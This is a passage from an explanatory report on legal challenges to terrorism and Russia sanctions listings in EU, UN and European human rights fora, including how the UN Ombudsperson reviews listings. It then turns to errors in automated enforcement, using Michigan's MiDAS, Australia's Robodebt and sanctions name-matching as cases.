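The evidence also tends to belong to a government outside the EU, which need not share it. The EU could lose a case against a real terrorist financier because the United States withheld the proof. Soon after the judgment, European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013) described the approach as similar to the one the courts already took to the EU's own sanctions against Iran, but possibly more controversial for UN designations. The court in effect accepted that some justified listings might be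 struck down, rather than let any listing stand whenever the government behind it would not disclose its evidence.

### Nada and Al-Dulimi at the European Court of Human Rights

Switzerland is outside the EU, so people there could not use the Luxembourg courts. They could complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears cases against countries that have signed the European Convention on Human Rights. That court can find that a country violated the Convention but cannot annul a listing.

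Nada won at the European Court of Human Rights in September 2012, three years after the UN had removed him from its sanctions list. The court found that Switzerland had violated his right to private and family life and his right to an effective remedy. Switzerland argued that the UN had left it no choice about the travel ban, but the court found that it had some, though limited, room to adapt the ban to a man living in a tiny enclave. The court also criticised Switzerland for waiting more than four years to tell the UN committee that Swiss prosecutors had closed their case.

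This reasoning let the court avoid deciding whether human rights or the UN Charter should prevail in a direct conflict. It also applies to many cases in which officials say they have no choice, because they often have more discretion than they claim, even if only to pass on what they know.

*Al-Dulimi and Montana Management v. Switzerland* (2016) concerned UN sanctions related to Iraq. The UN had listed Khalaf Al-Dulimi as a former head of finance for Saddam Hussein's secret services, and Switzerland planned to confiscate his and his company's assets and transfer them to a fund for Iraq's reconstruction. The Swiss courts had checked only that the names were on the UN's list and that the assets belonged to them. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to a fair hearing. It held that countries must read a UN resolution as allowing courts enough scrutiny to prevent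 arbitrary listings, unless the resolution clearly excludes court review.

The Strasbourg court's standard in Al-Dulimi is weaker than the Luxembourg court's in Kadi II. Under Kadi II, the authority has to prove its reasons for the listing. Al-Dulimi was entitled to a genuine chance to bring evidence to a court and show that his listing was arbitrary, so most of the burden fell on him. Strasbourg's approach is easier to reconcile with the UN Charter, but it helps less when the listed person does not know what the evidence is.

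### HM Treasury v Ahmed

The UK Supreme Court reached a similar result on narrower grounds. In *HM Treasury v Ahmed* (January 2010), it considered two orders that ministers had made without a vote in Parliament to carry out UN sanctions. One let the Treasury freeze the assets of anyone it had reasonable grounds to suspect might be involved in terrorism, which went further than resolution 1373 required. The other applied the 1267 list and gave people no effective way to challenge their listing in court. The judges quashed the first order and the part of the second that applied the list, because only Parliament could authorise such a serious interference with basic rights.

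The court refused to delay the effect of its ruling. Parliament restored the first order retroactively within two weeks, and the EU regulation still froze the assets of people on the UN list. A fairer permanent law followed that December. It let the Treasury freeze a person's assets for up to 30 days on reasonable suspicion of involvement in terrorism, but required reasonable belief for a longer freeze. It also gave people a full appeal to a court. Lowering the threshold only for the first month seems a sensible way to meet an emergency without letting a freeze based on suspicion last for years.

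### Winning and staying on the list

Kadi's litigation lasted eleven years and seven months. He won every round after the first, but he came off the list only when the UN removed him in 2012. The United States kept him on its own list until 2014. The Court of Justice still saw value in the final judgment, because an annulment treats the listing as if it had never existed, which may restore a person's reputation.

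Most people who challenge EU sanctions today are on lists the EU itself draws up, especially those concerning Russia's war against Ukraine. They face a different obstacle because their listings expire unless the EU Council renews them. Until September 2026, the Council renewed the main Russia list every six months. Each renewal is a new legal act, so a judgment about one may leave the next in force.

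Dmitry Pumpyanskiy, a Russian businessman, lost his first case in 2023 and won his second in June 2024, when the General Court annulled three decisions to keep him listed. He stayed on the list because his lawsuit did not cover the renewal of March 2024, as his lawyers explained in Lansky's *General Court of the European Union annulled sanctions against our client*. He won again in April and September 2025. The EU Council had relied on executive posts that he no longer held, according to Fleming-Jones (2025), in *EU court annulled Council's Pumpyanskiy decision on eve of Russia sanctions rollover*. After one of these wins, his lawyers, who are not neutral, called the system a "perpetuum mobile of illegality".

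The grounds for a listing can also expire faster than they did for Kadi. The EU listed Oleg Tkach, a former Russian senator, in March 2022 for voting to ratify treaties with the separatist regions of eastern Ukraine. In September 2026 the General Court held that the vote justified the original listing but not the 2024 and 2025 renewals, because he had since left Russian politics. It refused to treat his silence about the invasion as support for it, given how harshly Russia punishes critics. Meduza's *EU court overturns 2024 and 2025 sanctions decisions against former Russian senator* (2026) reported that he remained listed under a March 2026 decision and had filed another lawsuit.

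A court can annul a listing without clearing the person of wrongdoing. A Moldovan court sentenced the oligarch Vladimir Plahotniuc to 19 years in prison for bank fraud and other crimes in April 2026, and he has appealed. In November the Court of Justice still upheld the annulment of his 2023 EU listing, because the EU Council had relied on Moldovan criminal investigations without checking whether Moldova had respected his right to judicial protection. An authority that adopts another's accusation must therefore check how it was made. Plahotniuc is still on the list, according to The Insider's *EU loses court battle over sanctions against convicted Moldovan oligarch Vladimir Plahotniuc* (2026), because the EU Council adopted a new decision in April 2026 and added allegations of election interference.

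The authority should be able to decide again on a listing if the only fault was procedural or if new evidence appears. Relisting is harder to defend when the authority repeats reasons that a court has already rejected.

### How sanctioned people have fared since 2024

The General Court received 63 new sanctions cases in 2024 and 105 in 2025, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the General Court* (2026). It closed 71 in 2025, 53 of them by judgment, and had 125 pending at year's end. Of the new cases, 84 concerned Russia's war or related matters, according to the same institution's commentary on the figures. Few listed people sue. The main Russia list alone held about 2,600 people and entities in March 2026, according to *Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026), a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

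The statistics do not show how often applicants win. Sergei Glandin, a sanctions lawyer, said that rulings for applicants far outnumbered those for the EU in autumn 2026, according to the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ (*Адвокат Гландин отметил успехи оспаривания санкций в Суде ЕС*, 2026). His work gives him an interest in saying so, and one season's rulings are a small sample. *The Strange Game of Oligarchs Challenging Sanctions*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that governments usually win, but its examples come from Britain and Australia, where it says courts give governments broad discretion.

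Individual challenges have had mixed results. Besides Pumpyanskiy and Tkach, successful applicants include Maya Tokareva, who won annulments in September 2024 and February 2025 (Lester, 2025, *EU Court annuls Maya Tokareva listings*). But Roman Abramovich lost his latest challenge in September 2026. German Khan, a co-founder of Alfa Group, lost his appeal in November (The Moscow Times, 2026, *EU Court Rejects Russian Billionaire German Khan's Sanctions Appeal*). Applicants seem to do best when they have left the position that got them listed, or when the EU relied mainly on a family tie.

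Interim relief is almost impossible to get. The General Court disposed of four requests in sanctions cases in 2025 and granted none. Financial loss rarely counts as urgent, because judges assume that money can repair it later. Damages are also hard to get. Direct actions in the category that includes sanctions cases took about 23 months on average to reach judgment in 2025, excluding 404 near-identical pension cases. A listing could be renewed three or four times in that period. Applicants can amend a pending case to cover new renewals, if they do so in time.

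In September 2026 the EU Council renewed the main Russia list for 36 months instead of six, as Großwald's *Council Renews the EU's Russia Individual Listings for 36 Months* (2026) reported. A typical judgment may now arrive before the next renewal, which should make winning more useful to a listed person. But people whose circumstances change may wait longer before governments review their cases again.

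The same decision removed two billionaires, Alisher Usmanov and Mikhail Fridman, from the EU list. Fridman had won an annulment in April 2024, but it covered only the period from February 2022 to March 2023, and he stayed on the list for more than two years after the ruling. After the EU removed the two men, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania put them on their national lists.

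## How does the UN Ombudsperson review a listing, and with what results?

Kadi was removed from the UN's 1267 list in October 2012 after petitioning the Ombudsperson, the independent official who reviews removal requests. His eleven years of lawsuits against the EU did not get him off that list. The UN committee had removed Abousfian Abdelrazik through the same process in November 2011, more than two years after he flew home from Khartoum. A removal through the Ombudsperson ends the UN freeze and travel ban everywhere, although a country can keep the person on its own list.

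### How the office gained its power

The Security Council created the office in December 2009 with resolution 1904. The first Ombudsperson, the Canadian judge Kimberly Prost, started work in 2010. She could gather information about a case, question the listed person and set out the main arguments for the committee, which was far more than the focal point could do at the time. But she could not recommend an outcome, and the committee still needed consensus to remove anyone from the list.

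Resolution 1989, which the Council adopted in June 2011, allowed the Ombudsperson to make recommendations and changed what happens when governments disagree. If the Ombudsperson recommends delisting, the sanctions on the person lapse 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all fifteen members agree to keep them. A committee member that cannot persuade the other fourteen can still refer the question to the Security Council, where five members hold a veto, and the sanctions continue while the Council decides. If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name on the list, it stays there unless a committee member requests its removal and the committee agrees by consensus.

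Before 2011, one government's objection was enough to keep a name on the list. Now, if the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name and the committee can't agree, the name comes off by default. A single government can still obstruct a removal, but only by taking the case to the full Council and arguing against a written report. According to the United Nations, the committee had never overturned a recommendation as of early 2024.

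### A petition from start to finish

A listed person can petition in any language, by post or email, according to the United Nations' *For Future Petitioners*. The Ombudsperson returns repeat requests that contain nothing new and forwards the rest to the committee. The time limits start that day.

Most of what outsiders know about recent cases comes from half-yearly letters to the Security Council by Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia. He became Ombudsperson in early 2022, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Ex-CJ Richard Malanjum now UN Security Council’s Ombudsperson* (2022). The dates below are for case 107, Yassine Chekkouri's petition, and come from Malanjum's *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson* (2024).

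| Stage | Time allowed | Case 107 |
|---|---|---|
| Information-gathering | Four months, plus up to two more | 23 June to 23 December 2023 |
| Dialogue with the petitioner, and writing the report | Two months, plus up to two more | Until 23 April 2024 |
| Translation, and presentation to the committee | Depends partly on the translators | Until 21 June 2024 |
| Decision to delist | About 60 days after the committee considers the report | 23 August 2024 |
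| Formal notice, with a redacted report | Follows the decision | 6 September 2024 |

Chekkouri waited fourteen months after the committee received his petition, and he remained under sanctions throughout. The committee decided four other cases between July 2024 and March 2025, each in twelve to fourteen months. That is faster than the EU's General Court, where the comparable average is about 23 months, but it would be far too slow for a shopkeeper who has rent due within days.

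During the first stage, the Ombudsperson writes to the committee's members, the designating state, the petitioner's countries of nationality and residence, and any other government that may have relevant information. He asks for detailed information and supporting documents. He also consults the Monitoring Team, a group of experts who track Al-Qaida and ISIL for the committee. He can shorten this stage if the designating state does not oppose the removal, but it took at least six months in all five cases.

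Some governments answer with a detailed file, and others send only their opinion on whether the person should stay on the list. In the two cases that ended between April and September 2024, seven governments never replied. Malanjum described the Monitoring Team's information on the four cases then pending as "not extensive".

Some of the evidence is secret. Malanjum (2025) reported in *Lettre datée du 28 mars 2025* that by March 2025 the office had 22 standing arrangements with governments for access to classified information, and one ad hoc arrangement. These let the two sides settle in advance how a government will share its material and how much of it may appear in the report, which matters because the time limits leave little room to negotiate once a case has begun. But the Ombudsperson, like the EU's judges, cannot make a foreign government hand over its intelligence.

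In the dialogue stage, the petitioner answers questions, usually in a long interview in the country where he lives. The Ombudsperson may also meet officials there, some of whom will discuss security matters only in person. Meeting the petitioner in person is not always possible. One government told the Ombudsperson it would stop him from seeing the petitioner, so he held the interview by video (United Nations, 2021). In a later case, security concerns ruled out direct contact, so Ombudsperson Malanjum spoke to a relative and a lawyer who had filed the petition on the man's behalf.

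The Ombudsperson then writes a "comprehensive report" with a recommendation, and presents it to the committee once the UN has translated it into its six official languages. Governments that supplied information but do not sit on the committee can now read the report and attend the presentation, though they must leave before the members discuss it. The petitioner does not attend, so the committee hears his side only from the Ombudsperson.

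A refusal takes effect faster than a removal. In cases 106, 108 and 111, the committee decided to keep the person on the list on the same day that Malanjum presented his report. Chekkouri and Lionel Dumont, the petitioner in case 109, each waited about two months after the presentation to be removed, because the rules give governments that time to object. During that time, the person stays under sanctions even though an independent reviewer has recommended removal. Until at least 2024, governments had never used this period to overturn a recommendation.

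### Why the review looks only at the present

The Ombudsperson asks whether there is enough information to provide a "reasonable and credible basis" for the listing. This is a lower standard than proof in a criminal trial, but it requires more than an accusation. A record of a payment to a known recruiter might meet it if the petitioner could not explain the payment. An anonymous tip that nobody can check probably would not.

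The test applies to the current listing, so the Ombudsperson does not rule on whether the committee was right to list the person at the time. Malanjum stressed that his report considers only the information he gathers during the review, and that he makes no assumptions about what the committee saw when it made the listing.

There are reasonable grounds for this approach. The sanctions are meant to prevent future attacks, so the practical question is whether the person is dangerous now. The Ombudsperson may also never see the original file, which contained nothing from the petitioner. Malanjum wrote that such a person "has not been accorded due process at the time of his listing". Once the petitioner has given his account, governments that want to defend the listing have to answer it, and Malanjum expects them to offer more than the published summary of reasons.

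It also makes removal easier for governments to accept, since they can take someone off the list without admitting a mistake. But it disadvantages people whom the committee should never have listed. Malanjum acknowledged that the evidence may show no link to Al-Qaida or ISIL even when the person was listed. Such a petitioner still receives the same decision as one who supported Al-Qaida and later stopped. The Ombudsperson will hear a petitioner who maintains, as Abdelrazik did, that he never met the criteria for listing, but a petitioner who proves this gets no declaration of it to show his bank.

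The Ombudsperson also examines the evidence behind a conviction or an acquittal and draws his own conclusions rather than treating the judgment as decisive, because the national court may have been answering a different question. This can help a petitioner whose conviction rested on weak evidence or concerned events long ago, but it can hurt one who was counting on an acquittal.

The interview is unusually important because the Ombudsperson assesses the petitioner's present situation. Bank records can show where a man's money went in 2001, but they provide little evidence of what he believes now. Malanjum considers meeting in person critical for judging a petitioner's credibility and state of mind.

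### What petitioners and the public get to read

Until 2024, a petitioner received only a summary of the analysis in his case. Under Resolution 2734, adopted that June, petitioners instead receive a redacted copy of the comprehensive report, whether or not the petition succeeds. The redactions are supposed to cover only security concerns. Malanjum thought this gave petitioners a nearly complete account of the information and the reasons for the recommendation. The petitioner in case 106, who lost on 5 July 2024, received his copy within two weeks.

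This is a large improvement for a petitioner who has lost, because he can see which of his answers failed to persuade the Ombudsperson and look for better evidence before trying again. But he receives the report only after the decision. During the review he has to work from the published summary of reasons and whatever the Ombudsperson is free to tell him, so he may discover an error in the analysis too late to challenge it in that petition.

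The published summary of the allegations can also stay out of date. Each review tests those allegations, and Malanjum repeatedly asked the committee to consider updating the summary when a person remains on the list. Otherwise, an allegation that the Ombudsperson has found baseless could stay on a public website because a different allegation was sound. The person would have to answer the baseless allegation again in his next petition, and any bank that screens customers against the list could read it in the meantime.

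When someone petitions again, the five permanent members of the Council can consult the Ombudsperson's earlier reports on that person, but elected members and the designating state may not have them. Malanjum proposed sharing those reports with every government involved and attaching them to the new report.

The UN publishes a petitioner's name only if it removes him from the list, and it keeps all the comprehensive reports confidential. The record for Dumont gives the dates of each stage but no reasons, so an outsider can't tell whether governments had been wrong about him from the beginning or he had changed. In 2024 Malanjum suggested publishing redacted reports on people who had been removed from the list. He also recognized the risk that a government may refuse to share intelligence if it expects to read about it later. By March 2025 he was waiting to raise the idea with the committee's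 next chair, whom the Council had not yet appointed.

### The results so far

By 28 March 2025 the office had accepted 112 petitions, and the committee had decided 105 of them after a full review. It granted 72 and refused 33, according to Malanjum. As a result, the committee removed 67 people and 28 organisations from the list, and it deleted one more organisation because it was already listed under another name. Four other people were removed before their reviews finished, and one petitioner withdrew. Lawyers assisted petitioners in 64 of the 112 cases.

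A success rate of 69% is high for any kind of appeal. When the committee's members reviewed all 488 names between 2008 and 2010, they removed about one in eleven. The two figures are not directly comparable, because people with a good case are more likely to petition and many listings had weakened with time before the Ombudsperson saw them. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the committee's review left many unjustified names in place.

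The share of petitions granted has fallen, though. By late 2021 the committee had granted 65 petitions and refused 23, a success rate of 74%. Between then and March 2025 it granted seven and refused ten. Seventeen cases are too few to prove much. The people with the clearest cases may have applied first, or the newer listings may rest on better evidence. Malanjum may also have been stricter than his predecessors. Without published reports, there is no good way to choose between these explanations.

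People also leave the list without an independent review. Since 2011, a removal request from the designating state has taken effect unless the whole committee opposes it. In October 2026 the committee used this route to remove two regional leaders of the Al-Nusrah Front, a Syrian armed group, and a Kuwaiti who raised funds for it, according to a press release in Mr. Sanctions' *October 26, 2026* (2026). The committee had already taken the group off the list, and the Council had removed its former leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa. The three men did not need to show that the case against them was weak, because the government behind the listing wanted it to end.

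### Why so few people apply

The office accepted one new petition in the year to March 2025. That is fewer than one would expect, given that the list holds a few hundred names and the process grants most requests. Some listed people are dead or in hiding, and others are active ISIL members with nothing to gain from an interview. Malanjum thought petitions were also few because many people on the list do not know the office exists.

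Within three working days of publishing a new name, UN staff notify the diplomatic missions of the countries where they believe the person lives and holds nationality, according to the Charity & Security Network. They used to take two weeks. The person hears about the listing, and about the right to challenge it, only if officials in those countries pass the message on, and officials have little reason to hurry if their country wants the person under sanctions.

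Malanjum tried to make up for this. His office published a booklet in April 2024, which the UN later released in all its official languages, and he gave talks in South-East Asia, a region that earlier efforts had missed. He also tried to recruit lawyers to help petitioners for free. A petition does not have to follow strict rules, but people who write their own sometimes contradict themselves. A lawyer can help them avoid this.

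### Money and independence

On paper, the Ombudsperson takes no instructions from governments, and the Council has repeatedly affirmed this. Malanjum took this seriously. He refused to tell governments which way he was leaning before his report was ready, and warned them not to try to "influence or coax" him towards a particular outcome.

The Ombudsperson's terms of employment were much weaker than a judge's. Prost complained in 2014 and 2015 that the UN had never set up a separate office for her and that her contract did not protect her independence enough. The *Compendium* of the High Level Review of United Nations Sanctions, which quotes her complaint, noted that the UN employed the Ombudsperson on the same terms as the experts who work under the direction of sanctions committees. Yet the office's legitimacy depends largely on its independence from the committee and the Council. In 2024,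 Malanjum reported that the UN Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, increasingly let him manage his own team, but that its measures had not resolved the structural problems.

The situation worsened in 2025, when the UN was short of cash. Malanjum was a consultant whose contract depended on budget approval, and the UN could no longer guarantee that approval for longer periods. A judge in that position might worry about offending whoever controls the budget. Nothing in the record suggests that Malanjum changed a recommendation for this reason, but a petitioner has to take that on trust.

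The shortage also affected individual cases. Shortly before one trip, the Secretariat told Malanjum it had no money for his travel. He had to cancel interviews with the petitioner and a character witness, and meetings with officials in the capital. The committee agreed to extend the dialogue stage by two months, and he made the trip once funding was available. The dates suggest this was case 110, in which he submitted his report almost six months after the dialogue began. He considered the delay tolerable because the petitioner had agreed to it, but he did not want it to become a precedent.

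Translation takes longer too, so Malanjum could not decide as quickly as before whether to accept a petition, and finished reports took longer to reach the committee. In the five cases decided between July 2024 and March 2025, 8 to 14 weeks passed between the submission of the report and its presentation. The Ombudsperson has already finished investigating and made his decision by the time he submits a report. If he recommends removing someone from the list, that person stays under sanctions for those weeks partly because the UN has too few translators.

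On 4 March 2025 Malanjum resigned, with effect from 1 October. The rules allowed him to serve until February 2027 at the latest, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 21 June 2024 from the Secretary-General* (2024). He gave no reason for his departure in his report. He said he had given early notice so that the Secretariat could find a successor without leaving the post vacant.

The post has been vacant before. Catherine Marchi-Uhel, the second Ombudsperson, left in 2017, and Daniel Kipfer Fasciati did not start until 2018. During one vacancy the staff carried on "informally" under interim instructions, and a UN update at the time left out all substantive issues. The Ombudsperson has no deputy who can take over. Staff can collect documents and answer letters, but they lack the authority to make the recommendation a petitioner needs.

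A change of Ombudsperson can disrupt a case even when the successor starts immediately. Malanjum accepted case 112 in March 2025 and told the petitioner about his resignation. If that case took as long as the ones before it, its report would be due around January 2026, more than three months after he left. A successor can read the file, but if Malanjum had already interviewed the petitioner, the successor would have to repeat the interview or rely on Malanjum's impression.

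The office is also temporary. Its mandate ends on 17 June 2027 unless the Council renews it, as it has done several times since 2009. The sanctions have had no expiry date since 2002, so if Council members could not agree on a renewal, the listings would remain but the independent review would end.

### Fair outcomes and a more respectable list

The office clearly benefits people on the list. Someone outside the governments concerned reads the evidence, including some that is secret, and listens to the petitioner. Petitioners have had a good chance of success, and those who succeed are removed from the UN list itself. Even those who lose now learn most of the reasoning, whereas Nada could not even find out who had listed him.

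Critics answer that the office is still not a court. The Ombudsperson cannot award compensation or order a government to produce evidence. In 2012 Ben Emmerson, then the UN's independent expert on human rights in counter-terrorism, argued that the Ombudsperson's decisions should be final rather than recommendations to a political committee. The Court of Justice was similarly critical of the UN's procedures in Kadi II in 2013.

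Some of these criticisms matter less in practice than they seem to, because the committee has never overturned a recommendation, which makes recommendations work much like decisions. But it is hard to know how far that record reflects the strength of the office. An Ombudsperson who quietly avoided recommendations that a powerful government would fight would have the same record, and the reports are secret, so this is impossible to check. The first case that a permanent member takes to the Council will test the office's strength better than the unopposed recommendations have.

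The more troubling criticism is that the review benefits the list as well as the people on it. Malanjum told EU officials in April 2024 that his mandate "enhances the legitimacy" of the sanctions. He meant this in the office's favour, and it is if the legitimacy is deserved. Governments are more willing to enforce a list that people have a fair way to get off. But the office makes the whole list look better, including the entries of people who have never heard of the Ombudsperson, and nobody independent has reviewed most of those entries. The 72 successful petitions show that many listings could not survive a review, which is poor evidence that the remaining ones would.

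The office does harm if it has let governments avoid a proper tribunal that they would otherwise have accepted. They seem unlikely to have done so, since they spent years offering nothing better than the focal point and created the office only after the judges in Luxembourg had threatened to stop enforcing their list in Europe. The office would also do real damage if courts treated it as a reason not to examine listings themselves. European judges declined to do that, which probably helped the Ombudsperson too, because governments had more reason to accept her recommendations when a court might otherwise strike the listing down.

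## How do automated enforcement decisions go wrong, and how do errors spread?

Many entries on the 1267 list were removed after the Ombudsperson reviewed them, although governments had chosen each one. Automated enforcement also produces many wrongful decisions. Some come from bad rules or bad data, but others would occur even with excellent software.

### Why most flags are wrong when targets are rare

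Suppose a payment network screens 10 million customers, of whom 100 finance terrorism. Its software catches 99% of the financiers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 99 financiers and about 10,000 other customers, so only about 1% of the flags are right.

The chance that a flagged shopkeeper is guilty is about one in a hundred, even though the software clears 99.9% of innocent customers. An employee who knows the 99.9% figure might assume that the shopkeeper is almost certainly guilty, confusing how often the software flags innocent people with how often flagged people are innocent. Statisticians call this mistake the base-rate fallacy.

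Catching more financiers would barely help, because the network misses only one. For half of its flags to be right, it would have to wrongly flag only one innocent customer in 100,000, a hundredfold improvement. The same software would work well on a common offence. If 5% of the 10 million customers were breaking a rule, about 98% of the flags would be right.

A second check can also help. If comparing passports cleared 99% of the innocent people and 1% of the financiers, about 100 innocent people and 98 financiers would remain. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If both rely on the same wrong birth year in the same database, the second check will repeat the first one's mistake.

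A flag that is right 1% of the time is a poor reason to freeze an account, but it can still be a good reason to review one. One employee spending ten minutes on each file could review all 10,100 flagged accounts in about a year, which is little work for finding 99 terrorist financiers.

### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find claimants who had obtained benefits by fraud. The agency's own rules caused much of the trouble that followed. The rarity of fraud does not explain the trouble on its own, because benefit fraud is much more common than terrorist financing.

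*Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how MiDAS made fraud findings. MiDAS compared claimants' records with the wages their employers had paid and sent a questionnaire when it found a discrepancy. Claimants had ten days to answer if they had chosen electronic letters and fourteen if they used the post. If a claimant did not answer in time, MiDAS recorded that she had intentionally misled the agency. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even when she also said she had not meant to give false information. The software could not judge intent, which separates fraud from a mistake.

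Some of the discrepancies came from the agency's arithmetic. The claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, alleged that MiDAS used a formula called income spreading, which averaged a person's earnings over a whole quarter. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job and truthfully reports no income for the other eight. The formula divides $6,500 by thirteen and gives her $500 for every week, so she appears to have lied eight times. The agency later acknowledged a similar problem in some of the cases it reversed, where employers had reported quarterly wages that people had not earned in the weeks they claimed benefits.

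MiDAS also often accused people without all the information it needed, apparently because of a major fault in importing data. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reported the fault, citing records that the Detroit Free Press obtained.

Once a claimant missed the deadline, the default rule required her to prove that she hadn't lied, whereas Kadi II requires the opposite burden of proof in the EU. Many people had innocent reasons for not answering. The claimants alleged that MiDAS went back over six years of claims and sent questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped using. The agency's new form didn't give the facts behind the suspicion or make clear that answering was required, though a consulting firm had recommended both. The firm had also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find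 fraud because it seemed too punitive.

The notices that followed explained why the agency thought it had overpaid the claimant, but not why it thought she had done anything on purpose. She had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent her a demand for the money, then took her tax refunds, and the agency could take part of her wages. The fraud penalty was up to four times the overpayment, which she also had to repay.

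Patti Jo Cahoo, for whom the lawsuit is named, had collected benefits in the first half of 2013. Her former employer said she had left voluntarily, and in May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account and emailed her to check it. A year later, it found her guilty of fraud because she had not replied, and demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. She admitted that she had periodically deleted the agency's emails and had not read its letters, because she was no longer seeking benefits. Ignoring the messages was careless, but it was not evidence that she had lied in 2013.

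Letters to Kristen Mendyk went to an address she had left. MiDAS took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages between 2014 and 2016. The agency's witness said an examiner had made the findings against her, but the computer log marked changes made seconds apart as "batch", the label for an automatic step. Mendyk conceded that she had misreported her wages but said it was an honest mistake. She later signed a settlement in which she admitted fraud and agreed to pay $6,793.70, down from the $32,748 the agency had first demanded. Her case shows how hard it can be to tell which of these claimants were guilty.

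### How wrong MiDAS was

The best-known error rate for MiDAS, 93%, comes from a state review of 22,427 of about 53,600 cases, according to The Washington Times (2017). Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* applies this rate to more than 60,000 fraud findings, but the agency's full review gives a lower figure.

Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed, according to the State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70%. The reversal rate was 85% for the 40,195 findings that the automated system MiDAS had made by itself, and 44% for those in which an investigator had also taken part.

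The agency said that most of the people whose fraud findings it reversed had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. It was judging its own work and had some interest in saying this. Even if it was right, a fraud finding greatly increased what a claimant owed. Someone overpaid $1,000 by mistake had to repay $1,000, but a fraud finding raised the debt to $5,000 plus interest and stayed on her record.

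Few people inside the agency had a financial reason to look for the mistakes. Kohl reports that the agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3 million to more than $69 million within about a year. That growth could have been taken as a warning, or as proof that the new system was catching cheats. According to a vendor Kohl quotes, officials came to the company only after newspapers had made the automatic fraud decisions a big issue, and said, "I guess maybe you should turn it off now." The agency stopped those decisions in August 2015, after 22 months.

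Turning off the automated system did not correct the earlier findings. Claimants sued, and Sander Levin, a member of Congress, pressed the state to review its cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that he called for a review of all of them when the 93% figure came out in December 2016. The agency finished the review in August 2017, two years after it stopped the automatic decisions. A $20 million class settlement followed.

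Karanicolas recommends that agencies plan in advance how to manage and retire failing systems. He also warns that risk assessments, the usual safeguard for government AI, are better at reducing structural harms than harms to individuals. An assessment of MiDAS might have estimated its overall error rate, but Cahoo still would not have known that she had a questionnaire to answer.

### Australia's Robodebt

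Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Its welfare agency, Centrelink, had long compared claimants' reported earnings with tax records. Staff looked into discrepancies and often contacted employers. From 2016, an online system later known as Robodebt left most of that work to claimants. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

Centrelink calculated benefits each fortnight, but the tax office's income figures covered much longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt averaged those figures across the fortnights. For example, a student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stop work and claim benefits for the other half. Her annual income is A$26,000, so the system records her as earning A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. She appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she claimed benefits. Michigan's income spreading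 had the same flaw, but averaging over a year can produce larger errors than averaging over a quarter.

Centrelink wrote to people asking them to confirm or correct their income. If they did not reply, or could not find payslips from years before, Centrelink used the average and sent a debt notice. As in Michigan, people had to disprove a debt that the government had never properly established. Centrelink was better placed to check their income because it had legal powers to get payroll records from employers.

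The law required Centrelink to use what people had actually earned in each fortnight, which an average could not prove. Government lawyers had warned of the problem in 2014, before the scheme began. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging was not enough to establish a debt. Centrelink did not challenge his rulings. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt could not read them, and Centrelink went on averaging.

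The government conceded only in November 2019, in Deanna Amato's Federal Court case. Centrelink had taken her tax refund towards a debt of more than A$2,700. After she sued, it got her actual pay records and reduced the debt to A$1.48. The court declared the original debt invalid.

Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class settlement in 2021 and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023, a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, condemned the scheme as "crude and cruel".

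No figure for Robodebt is equivalent to Michigan's 85%. Some people did owe money, and a few probably owed about what the average suggested. In early 2017 ministers acknowledged that about a fifth of the people who had received letters were found to owe nothing after they explained, and presented this as the process working properly. That figure left out anyone who owed nothing but never managed to explain. The legal defect affected many more debts than the arithmetical one, because a debt based only on averaging was invalid even when the amount was correct.

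### Matching names against a list

MiDAS and Robodebt started from the right person's records. Sanctions screening can go wrong earlier, when the software decides whether a customer is the person on the list.

Comparing exact spellings would miss too many people. Arabic names, for example, have several common spellings in the Latin alphabet, and a sanctioned person can pick a different one. Screening software therefore looks for similar names and scores how close each pair is. One simple method counts the letters that must be added, removed or changed to turn one name into the other. By that measure, "Yusuf" and "Youssef", two spellings of the same name, are three steps apart, but the unrelated names "Nada" and "Nadal" are only one step apart. Better methods account for pronunciation and how common a name is, but none can show that two people with the same name are the same person.

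The firm then sets a threshold. A low threshold helps the software catch sanctioned people who have changed a few letters in their names, but it also makes the software flag many people who have nothing to do with the list. The incentive that leads firms to freeze accounts on weak evidence also leads them to set the threshold low.

Birth dates and nationalities can rule out most false matches if the list includes them and the firm uses them. TransUnion, one of the three big US credit bureaus, did not use them. In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California. The dealer's credit check returned an alert that his name matched names on a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people with whom Americans may not do business. A salesman told Ramirez that he was on a "terrorist list" and refused to sell him the car. His wife bought it in her name, and he cancelled a holiday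 in Mexico.

TransUnion's software had compared only Ramirez's first and last names with the list. In 2010, a federal appeals court had already upheld a verdict against the company for confusing another consumer, Sandra Cortez, with a much younger Colombian woman. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files had carried the same kind of alert during seven months of 2011.

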